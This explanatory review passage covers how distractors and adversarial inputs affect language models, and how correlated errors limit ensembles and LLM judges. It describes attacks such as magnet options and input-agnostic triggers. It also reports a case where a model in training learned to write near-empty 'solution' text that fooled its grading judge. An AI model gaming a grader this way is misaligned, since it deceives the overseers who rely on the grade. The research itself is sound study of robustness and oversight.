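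The comparison is also unfair to the model, because it gives R1 three chances to fail with triggers and only one without. If a model fails independently on 1.5% of its attempts, the probability of at least one failure in three is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 0.044$$

This is almost exactly the reported 4.5%. The smaller model's combined error rate of 8.0% is also no higher than three ordinary attempts could produce. A model's errors tend to fall on the same hard problems, so the true figure for three attempts is probably lower than this calculation suggests, and part of the increase may be real. A proper control would run each unaltered problem three times and count it as a failure if any answer was wrong.

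The evidence is better for the suggested answer, which alone doubled R1's error rate. But unlike the sentence about cats, it bears on the problem. In one geometry problem whose correct answer was 61, R1 calculated a length of 94, found contradictions when it checked, and finally gave 175 because the problem had suggested it. R1 treated the suggestion as a hint from the person who set the problem, much as a student might.

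Rajeev and colleagues also found that the triggers made answers longer. With a trigger, 28% of R1's responses and 26% of those from OpenAI's o1 were more than one and a half times as long as the response to the original problem. But the length of a reasoning model's responses varies between runs, and the researchers give no comparable figure for repeated runs without a trigger.

### When the extra information might matter

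In another well-known result on maths problems, the added text may not be irrelevant. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, tested language models on variations of school-level word problems. In one test, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause meant to have no effect on the answer, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were never released, so Opus wrote new ones in the same style for 945 problems. With all of these clauses included, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

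GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause could reasonably affect the calculation, and accepted only the 117 of 945 that could not. It rejected one saying that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the total. It accepted one that mentioned a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller order. On those 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points for all three models, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

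This result removes most of the evidence that current models fail on irrelevant clauses, but it doesn't show that greater capability fixed the weakness. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, improved just as the newer ones did, so the difference came from the test. Jia and Liang had guarded against this problem by trying their added sentences on people.

The new test has weaknesses too. It has only 117 problems, so each answer is worth almost a point and a small real effect would be easy to miss. GPT-5.5 and Opus also disagreed on many clauses. GPT-5.5 passed 12% of them and Opus passed 36%, although the drops were not significant under either model's selection. A larger problem is that language models checked the clauses. If models tend to treat the same irrelevant details as important, the checking model may reject exactly the clauses that mislead other models. People would have to judge the same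 clauses to rule this out.

Some failures don't depend on ambiguous additions. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) changed one phrase in the conditions of elementary problems, which changed the correct solution. This could reduce the performance of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 by 60%. The models kept solving the familiar problem after its meaning had changed. This is overstability, the weakness that AddSent also exploits.

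### Whether stronger models lose less

In tests with plausible but misleading passages, stronger models also do better but still lose accuracy. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested language models on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, adding fake paragraphs that led to a different answer. GPT-4 held up better than the other models tested, but its F1 still fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. Stronger models also tended to lose less under Si and colleagues' attacks on RACE.

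*Lost in the Noise* compares seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, whose eleven datasets cover reasoning, alignment and tool use as well as the question answering discussed earlier. Lee and colleagues report that hard distractors lowered the models' average scores by 30% to 81%.

Those percentages depend heavily on the researchers' use of the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. A small drop in a score already close to zero can therefore pull the whole average down. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with the 81% drop, one of the eleven scores fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages of the same scores, its drop is 45%. The table gives ordinary averages for all seven models.

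| Model | No distractor | Hard distractor | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 57.0 | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 57.1 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 59.8 | 21% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 54.2 | 26% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 63.5 | 40.5 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 40.3 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

The four stronger models lose between a fifth and just under a third of their score, and the three weaker ones lose more than a third. Greater capability therefore reduces the proportional loss but comes nowhere near eliminating it. The difference almost disappears when the loss is measured in points. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scores highest without a distractor, loses 23 points, and the weakest model loses 22. Neither measure is entirely fair, because a weak model has fewer points to lose.

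How much a strong model loses also depends on the task. On AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, hard distractors lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by less than 5 points and gpt-oss's by 3, but they cut DeepSeek-R1's from 76.0 to 41.4. Gemini's score fell much further on a test of retail customer-service tasks, from 74.8 to 25.2.

Some of these losses may come from distractors that a reasonable reader would also use. The filter intended to remove distractors that helped solve the problem discarded only 2.7% of the data, while a stricter check for ambiguity in the repeat of GSM-NoOp rejected 88% of the clauses. Lee and colleagues did not measure how well people do with the same distractors.

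All seven models date from 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. But all seven, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, are far more capable than anything Jia and Liang tested, so the results still count against the idea that the weakness ended with the models of 2017.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models used more tokens to reason. Harder questions may both need more reasoning and produce more errors, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failures. Giving models tools such as a search program and a calculator raised their scores on clean inputs but lowered them on inputs with distractors. A misleading passage could influence an early step, and later steps then built on the result.

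*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found something similar in models that accept images, comparing reasoning models with the base models they were developed from. The reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant visual cues more often, and more often mentioned them in wrong answers. They often used such a cue as evidence for their conclusion. Part of the difference could come from length, since a model that writes more has more chances to mention any detail.

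Training aimed at distractors reduced the damage. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding it both for answering correctly and for identifying the useful information in its input. The model's average score under hard distractors, again a harmonic mean, rose from 24.6 to 33.4. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 31.5, while ordinary training on worked examples lowered it to 16.7.

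## Whether BERT-style models fail on the same questions

An attack can lower two models' accuracy even if they fail on different questions. Si and colleagues built a version of AddSent for RACE that cut BERT's accuracy from 68.5% to 25.5% and that of ALBERT, a later BERT-style model, from 86.0% to 69.2%. BERT was therefore wrong on 74.5% of the altered questions and ALBERT on 30.8%. Because these add up to 105.3%, the two models' errors must overlap on at least 5.3% of the questions. The overlap would be 30.8% if BERT failed wherever ALBERT did, and about 23% if their errors were unrelated. Average accuracy alone doesn't show where in this range the overlap falls.

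To find out whether the models share a weakness, researchers have to compare their answers question by question. Most relevant studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and tested models from those years, so their results may not hold for current models.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two models that are each right 80% of the time agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two judges, discounts the agreement that chance would produce. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used it to compare the errors of image classifiers and people. Two models count as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong:

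$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here *p<sub>obs</sub>* is the share of questions on which the models agree, and *p<sub>exp</sub>* is the share expected if their errors are independent. Kappa is 1 if the models always succeed and fail together, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so *p<sub>exp</sub>* is 0.68. Now suppose both are wrong on the same 14%. Each is then wrong alone on 6%, and both are right on the remaining 74%, so *p<sub>obs</sub>* is 0.88. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63.

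Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two models are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of questions on which the second model would have to copy the first, if it failed independently on the rest. In the example, the second model copies the first on 62.5% of questions. When the first model is wrong, the second is wrong 62.5% of the time by copying and another 7.5% by chance (20% of the remaining 37.5%). The second model therefore also fails on 70% of the questions the first gets wrong, which is 14% of all questions.

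Kappa is harder to interpret when the two models' accuracies differ. For BERT and ALBERT under AddSent, kappa could not exceed 0.26, even if BERT failed on every question that ALBERT got wrong. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 questions.

A weakness that affects all questions equally doesn't raise kappa. If an attack makes each of two models fail on a random 90% of questions, both will be wrong on about 81% of them, but kappa will be about 0. The models share a serious weakness, but no question is harder than any other for both of them. Kappa and the raw overlap are both worth calculating because they measure different things.

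### Agreement on ordinary questions

Models share many errors even without an attack. Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, compared four pre-BERT neural systems and the logistic-regression baseline on 10,570 questions. They counted an answer as wrong unless it matched a reference answer exactly. BiDAF was wrong on 32.3% of questions and R-Net on 29.9%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, more than twice the 9.7% expected if their errors were independent, which gives a kappa of 0.57.

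For the other pairs of neural systems, kappa is between 0.52 and 0.62. It is only 0.24 to 0.27 between the logistic regression and any of the neural systems, partly because the logistic regression is wrong much more often. All five systems were wrong on 13.7% of the questions, compared with the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent.

One question that all five got wrong was "What is one of the largest music schools in Europe?" The answer, the Fryderyk Chopin University of Music, appears in a long sentence that lists several other universities and schools, so the original passage already contained distractors of the right type. But some of the overlap probably comes from the scoring. An answer with one word too many counts as wrong, and if the reference answers are too narrow, several systems may miss them in the same way.

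Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, made a similar comparison for BERT using MNLI, where the task, as in SNLI, is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They pretrained ten copies of BERT in each of five sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times. On 7% of items, BERT-Large, which has twice as many layers as BERT-Base, was right and BERT-Base was wrong. The reverse was true on 4.5%. The kappas in the table are derived from their figures and the models' average error rates.

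| Models compared | Items on which they differ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two BERT-Base copies, same pretraining, separate fine-tuning | 8.5% | 0.72 |
| Two BERT-Base copies, separate pretraining and fine-tuning | 10.6% | 0.65 |
| BERT-Base and BERT-Large | 11.5% | 0.60 |

Two separately trained copies of the same model fail on somewhat different questions. Repeating all of training reduces their agreement almost as much as doubling the number of layers does. Much of the apparent difference between two models may therefore come from variation between training runs.

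Some of the disagreement also comes from bad labels. Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-Large was 10 points more accurate overall on MNLI than BERT-Mini, their smallest model, but did worse on at least 4% of the items. When they read items that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong, they judged only 66% of the labels to be clearly correct, compared with 86% for other items.

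### One hundred copies of BERT

If the training data determined a model's weaknesses, copies trained on the same data would share them. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by fine-tuning one pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

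On ordinary MNLI items, the copies behaved almost identically. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, which implies a kappa of at least 0.74. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 items right and the same 526 wrong. If their errors had been independent, no item would have been missed by all 100. Some of the 526 items arguably have incorrect labels, while others require counting or world knowledge, such as how long a forearm is.

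McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to detect shortcuts that models tend to learn from MNLI. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any sentence that contains all its words. With this shortcut, a model would wrongly conclude that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". The table gives percent accuracy on five kinds of item in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Guessing would score 50%.

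| First sentence | Second sentence | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |
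| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Almost every copy failed on the last two kinds, so these weaknesses were shared. On the first three, the copies differed widely. A researcher who tested only one copy could have concluded that BERT can't tell a subject from an object, or that it usually can, depending on the copy.

The likely reason is that ordinary MNLI items rarely distinguish the shortcut from a better rule. A copy can reach 84% accuracy with either, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one it learns. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. On the items that test word overlap, the 100 copies fall into two groups, one that uses grammar fairly successfully and one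 that treats sentences almost as bags of words. These groups occupy separate low-error regions in the space of possible weights.

This is a problem for a strong form of the shared-data view. Training data can make a shortcut available to every model without making every model rely on it equally. But how much the copies vary also depends on the test. BERT's scores on AddSent barely changed from one training run to the next.

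### Wrong answers that attract every model

Lin, Zou and Ding (2021), in *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, looked for wrong answers that a model tends to choose whatever the question. They fine-tuned base and large versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa on RACE's multiple-choice questions. Each model scores one option at a time, together with the passage and question, and chooses the option with the highest score. Researchers can therefore enter any text as an extra option, including an answer to a question about something else.

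They collected 8,372 options from questions about 600 RACE passages and tried each one on 346 questions from other passages. An option's *interference score* is the share of questions on which it beats all four real options:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[S_i(a_k) > \max_j S_i(o_{i,j})\Big]$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for an option on question *i*, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the irrelevant option, and *o<sub>i,j</sub>* are the four real ones. The bracket equals 1 if the irrelevant option scores highest and 0 otherwise. For an ideal model, every irrelevant option would have an interference score of 0. If a model made mistakes but didn't favor particular irrelevant options, their interference scores would all be about the same.

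All six models strongly preferred some irrelevant options. They chose most of the irrelevant options at least occasionally, and some on about 80% of the questions. The strongest ones combined other options, such as "all the above". Lin, Zou and Ding call options that models often choose *magnet options*. Ordinary statements could be magnets too. "The passage doesn't tell us the end of the story of the movie" had an average interference score of about 0.34, although the questions had nothing to do with the movie.

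The models also tended to prefer the same options. The correlation between two models' interference scores averaged about 0.76, and models with the same architecture were more likely to have similar scores. But because this correlation compares options, it doesn't show whether two models fail on the same questions. If the sentence about the film wins on 34% of questions for each of two models, those may be the same questions, or the two sets may share only 12% of all questions if they overlap by chance.

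Lin and colleagues then replaced one wrong option in every question of the RACE test set with a magnet option. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the magnets.

| Model | Original options | With "A, B and C" | With the sentence about the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 61.4 | 9.4 | 38.1 |
| BERT-large | 68.1 | 16.7 | 52.4 |
| ALBERT-base | 68.3 | 21.7 | 33.4 |
| ALBERT-large | 75.2 | 6.4 | 50.6 |
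| RoBERTa-base | 73.8 | 16.6 | 65.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 29.7 | 79.8 |

With "A, B and C" as an option, five of the six models did worse than random guessing, which would score 25%. Error rates this high guarantee a large overlap. ALBERT-large was wrong on 93.6% of questions and BERT-base on 90.6%, so they must share errors on at least 84.2%. Even for the pair with the lowest error rates, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-base, the minimum overlap is 48.6%. Kappa can fail to show a weakness this widespread.

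The sentence about the film affects the models much less evenly, lowering ALBERT-base's score by 35 points and RoBERTa-large's by only 5. Given the averages, the weaker models must have failed on some of the same questions, but RoBERTa-large could have failed on almost entirely different questions from BERT-large.

Lin and colleagues found the magnets by querying models, although they call their method "model-independent". They chose their final list of 20 by the average interference score on the three large models, so the magnets are input-agnostic triggers tuned on three of the six models in the table. The effect carries over within a family. The base models played no part in choosing the final list, yet each lost more points to the sentence about the film than the large model of the same family did.

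The magnets didn't lower people's accuracy. Twenty people answered 20 questions, ten of which had a magnet in place of a wrong option. Their accuracy was 0.90 on the original questions and 0.94 on the altered ones. The test was small, but a slight rise would make sense, since a magnet replaces a wrong answer that someone wrote to be plausible.

### Where the preference for magnets comes from

The six models share training questions, but they also had similar pretraining. To find out which stage creates the preferences, Lin and colleagues compared the base models' interference scores before and after fine-tuning, using 1,000 random irrelevant options. The correlations were −0.02 for BERT and RoBERTa and −0.01 for ALBERT. The models had strong preferences before fine-tuning, but these didn't predict their preferences afterwards. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides the old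 biases and introduces new ones.

This suggests that the shared preferences come from the RACE questions, which fits the view that models learn shortcuts from common data. But a pretrained model has no trained component for scoring exam options, so its scores before fine-tuning may reflect little of what it learned in pretraining. Lin and colleagues also tested versions in which they trained only this scoring component. The correlations with the fully fine-tuned models were still low, at 0.07 for BERT, 0.09 for RoBERTa and 0.23 for ALBERT, and these versions answered only 29% to 39% of the questions correctly. Neither comparison would show whether pretraining affects which biases a model picks up easily.

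Retraining removed most of the weakness. Lin and colleagues added a fifth option, always wrong, to every training question, choosing it at random from the 400 options with the highest interference scores. The table gives the base models' accuracy in percent after this training.

| Test options | BERT-base | ALBERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| With "A, B and C" | 57.6 | 68.1 | 72.5 |
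| With the sentence about the film | 67.0 | 74.0 | 77.8 |

The interference scores also fell for 600 other strong magnets that the researchers had left out of the training, so the models had not just memorised the 400 used in training. All three models now did better when the sentence about the film was among the options than they did with the original options, presumably because they could rule it out and choose among the remaining three.

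However, the extra option was never correct in training, so the models may have learned to avoid "all the above" even when it is the right answer. RoBERTa similarly rejected correct answers in inserted sentences after retraining on AddSent. Ordinary accuracy changed little, but the models could still have this problem if "all the above" is the right answer to few RACE questions.

### Four models under four attacks

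Si and colleagues tested BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT on AdvRACE, a set of four altered versions of the 4,934 questions in the RACE test set. The first version uses AddSent. The second uses CharSwap, which swaps neighbouring letters inside important words, such as changing "parking" to "pakring", and affects 7.1% of all words. The other two replace the wrong answer options, one with phrases from the passage and the other with options generated by a language model.

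| Test | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| AddSent | 25.5 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| CharSwap | 48.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 94.0 |
| Extracted options | 32.9 | 44.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 95.9 |
| Generated options | 56.3 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 93.9 |

The figures are accuracy percentages. For the human scores, professional annotators answered 50 questions per test. They also judged at least 98% of the questions in each set to be answerable. Si and colleagues read the questions that people got wrong and attributed the errors to ordinary mistakes, such as misreading the original text.

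All four attacks harm every model, and the models rank in the same order on every test. AddSent separates them most, with BERT losing 63% of its score and ALBERT 20%. The generated options reduce each model's score by almost the same proportion, between 17.6% and 19.0%. Similar losses are no better evidence than unequal ones that the models fail on the same questions. With these options, BERT answered 43.7% of questions incorrectly and ALBERT 29.1%, so the two sets of errors could have no questions in common.

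The extracted options are more informative. BERT was wrong on 67.1% of these questions and XLNet on 56.0%, so both were wrong on at least 23.1%. By chance, both would be wrong on 37.6%, so even these averages can't show whether the models fail on the same questions more often than chance predicts. Si and colleagues released the test sets, so other researchers could run the models again and compare their errors on each question.

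Similar losses across models can mislead, as in one attack that Si and colleagues rejected. They used a program to paraphrase sentences in the passages, which lowered each of the four models' scores by 9 to 12 points. Annotators read 50 of the altered questions and judged 15 unanswerable, 13 of them because the paraphrase had lost key information. The models may well have failed together on such questions, which a careful reader could not have answered either.

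The researchers also rejected an attack that replaced words in the text with similar ones, because it was too specific to one model. The attack chose replacements by querying RoBERTa, which lost 13.0 points, while ALBERT lost 5.5, XLNet 5.2 and BERT 4.3. Similarly, on SQuAD, attacks from a search tuned on one system did much less damage to the others.

### Questions written to beat one model

People can also search for a model's weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions to fool BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, with one set for each model. They then tested newly trained copies of all three models on all three sets. The table gives F1 scores for the copies trained only on SQuAD.

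| Reader | Ordinary SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions that fool a strong model nearly always fool a weaker one too. BiDAF does even worse on questions written against BERT and RoBERTa than on those written against BiDAF itself. Questions written against a weaker model harm a stronger one much less. RoBERTa loses 22.0 points on questions written against BiDAF, which is 37% of the 59.6 points it loses on questions written against RoBERTa itself.

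The share is much higher between BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa loses 42.8 points on questions written against BERT, which is 72% of its loss on questions written against RoBERTa. BERT loses 58.0 points on questions written against RoBERTa, more than the 51.0 it loses on questions written against BERT. The 51.0 is based on a BERT score of 35.9. Retrained copies of BERT scored 29.4 in the earlier comparison, and using that score would raise the loss to 57.5, almost equal to the 58.0.

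Training on the questions written against BiDAF and RoBERTa gives further evidence that the two sets have something in common. After training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions written against it. Training on 10,000 questions written against RoBERTa raised this score to 41.0, and training on 10,000 written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised it to 39.9.

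Still, some weaknesses seem specific to one model. After both models were trained on SQuAD and all three new sets combined, BERT beat RoBERTa by 1.5 points on the questions written against RoBERTa, and RoBERTa beat BERT by 2.9 points on those written against BERT.

The writing instructions, which told people to avoid words from the passage, may explain part of the transfer. In samples of 100 questions, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. Questions that share few words with the passage would be hard for any model that relies on matching words, whichever model people were trying to beat. A control set written under the same instructions, but including questions the model answered correctly, would show how much selecting only the model's failures adds to the transfer.

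Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, compared models on 3,200 sentence pairs that people had written to fool BERT-Large or RoBERTa-Large. The predictions of ALBERT and BERT-base had a correlation of 0.70, and those of RoBERTa-base and a compressed version of it 0.65. DistilBERT, XLNet, XLM and BART had correlations above 0.50 with each other, but slightly negative ones with the RoBERTa models.

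Williams and colleagues use the heading "Different Models Make Similar Mistakes", but their results support that claim within groups of models but not across them. A correlation between predictions also counts the items that both models get right, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors.

### Agreement with newer models

More recent comparisons suggest that BERT-style models are a poor guide to where current language models fail. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared RoBERTa with newer models that generate text, on two document-labelling tasks. It measured the overlap between two models' errors as the number of documents both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. For the two models in the earlier example, which were each wrong on 20% of questions and both wrong on the same 14%, this would be 14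 / 26, or 0.54. RoBERTa's overlap with the newer models was 0.24 on one task and 0.27 on the other. The newer models overlapped with each other about 2.2 times as much.

Strong models from different companies can make many of the same errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of how well models classify passages from financial documents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were each wrong on 35 of 483 passages. They were both wrong on 27 passages, compared with the two or three expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.75. That is slightly higher than the kappa for two BERT-Base copies with the same pretraining, although the tasks differ. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, and the results don't show whether the shared errors come from training data, the models' behaviour or ambiguous passages.

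## Whether several models can check one another

If models fail on different questions, a group of them can catch one another's mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and a group's answer counts as right only if at least two members are right. If their errors are independent, the group fails on

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

or about 10% of questions, half the rate of a single model. If the three always fail together, the group fails on 20% and the vote achieves nothing. It can even do harm. If the models always fail in pairs, with a different pair each time, their errors spoil the vote on 30% of questions.

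Measures that compare two models at a time, such as kappa, don't determine how often a majority vote of three models will fail. Let *D* be the average share of questions on which a pair of models fails together, and *F* the share on which all three fail. The vote then fails on 3*D* − 2*F* of questions. If each model is wrong on 20% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 14%, *F* can be anything from 8% to 14%, so the vote could fail on anywhere from 14% to 26% of questions.

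### Pooled copies in 2017

Jia and Liang tested five designs both as a single model and as an ensemble. The table gives the ensemble's lead in F1 points.

| Design | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 4.5 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Match-LSTM | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| SEDT | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| ReasoNet | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Pooling models did not protect BiDAF against AddSent. Averaged over the five designs, pooling raised scores by 3 points on ordinary passages and by half a point under AddSent.

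This is a weak test of whether diversity helps, because the models in each ensemble had the same design and were trained on the same questions. An ensemble of BiDAF, ReasoNet and the Mnemonic Reader would have been more varied, but all three would still have been trained on the same data.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kappa ignores whether two models' wrong answers match. This matters when models vote or grade one another, because two different wrong answers at least show that something is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

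The study used answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. People would probably also agree more often than random choice predicts, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader.

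Two models from the same developer agreed more often than other pairs, by about 7 points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on HuggingFace, added about 8 points. Their regression also implies that two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13 to 14 points more often on Helm. Some of this accuracy effect could come from mislabelled questions, on which strong models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong.

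Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure they call CAPA. It has the same form as kappa, but it replaces the observed agreement with

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

where *D* is now the set of questions and *p*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) and *p*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) are the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. Suppose a question has four options and each model gives 0.7 to one wrong option and 0.1 to each of the others. If they favour the same wrong option, the inner sum is 0.52. If they favour different ones, it is 0.16. Kappa would count both cases as full agreement.

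Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. Similarity within a group rose with accuracy on both test sets. A shared developer can't explain this trend, and question difficulty explained little of it. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

Later models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

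### When one model grades another

Researchers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer or family. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

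In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because similar models may also be more accurate, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Keeping a judge from marking its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias toward similar models.

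Judges can also share a weakness unrelated to the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report one they came across while training a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw each question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. Training collapsed because the model learned to write a few words announcing a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

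The weakness first appeared in one model. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten input-agnostic triggers, all near-empty responses and some just a punctuation mark, on other judges and five sets of questions. The table shows how often judges accepted them, in percent.

| Judge | Average | Worst response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
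| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade with truncated answers | 0.1 | 2.9 |

Every general-purpose judge in the table shared the weakness, but to very different degrees. The last row shows the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the fragments matched the ten test responses. The retrained judge still agreed closely with people on normal answers, with a kappa of 0.90. However, training on the ordinary examples alone (the row above) had already removed most of the problem, and the fragments mainly helped with the worst cases.

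Asking one judge several times is not a reliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason step by step and vote over five attempts, the average false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

A panel of different judges could also do worse than its best member. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank response 57.7% of the time, GPT-4o 29.0% and o1 8.5%. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would accept it about 21% of the time, so o1 alone would be safer.

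### What a larger panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The majority label counted as correct. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth

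$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, and its best member's was 71.8%. On items from SNLI, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored 84.2%. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the first 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong.

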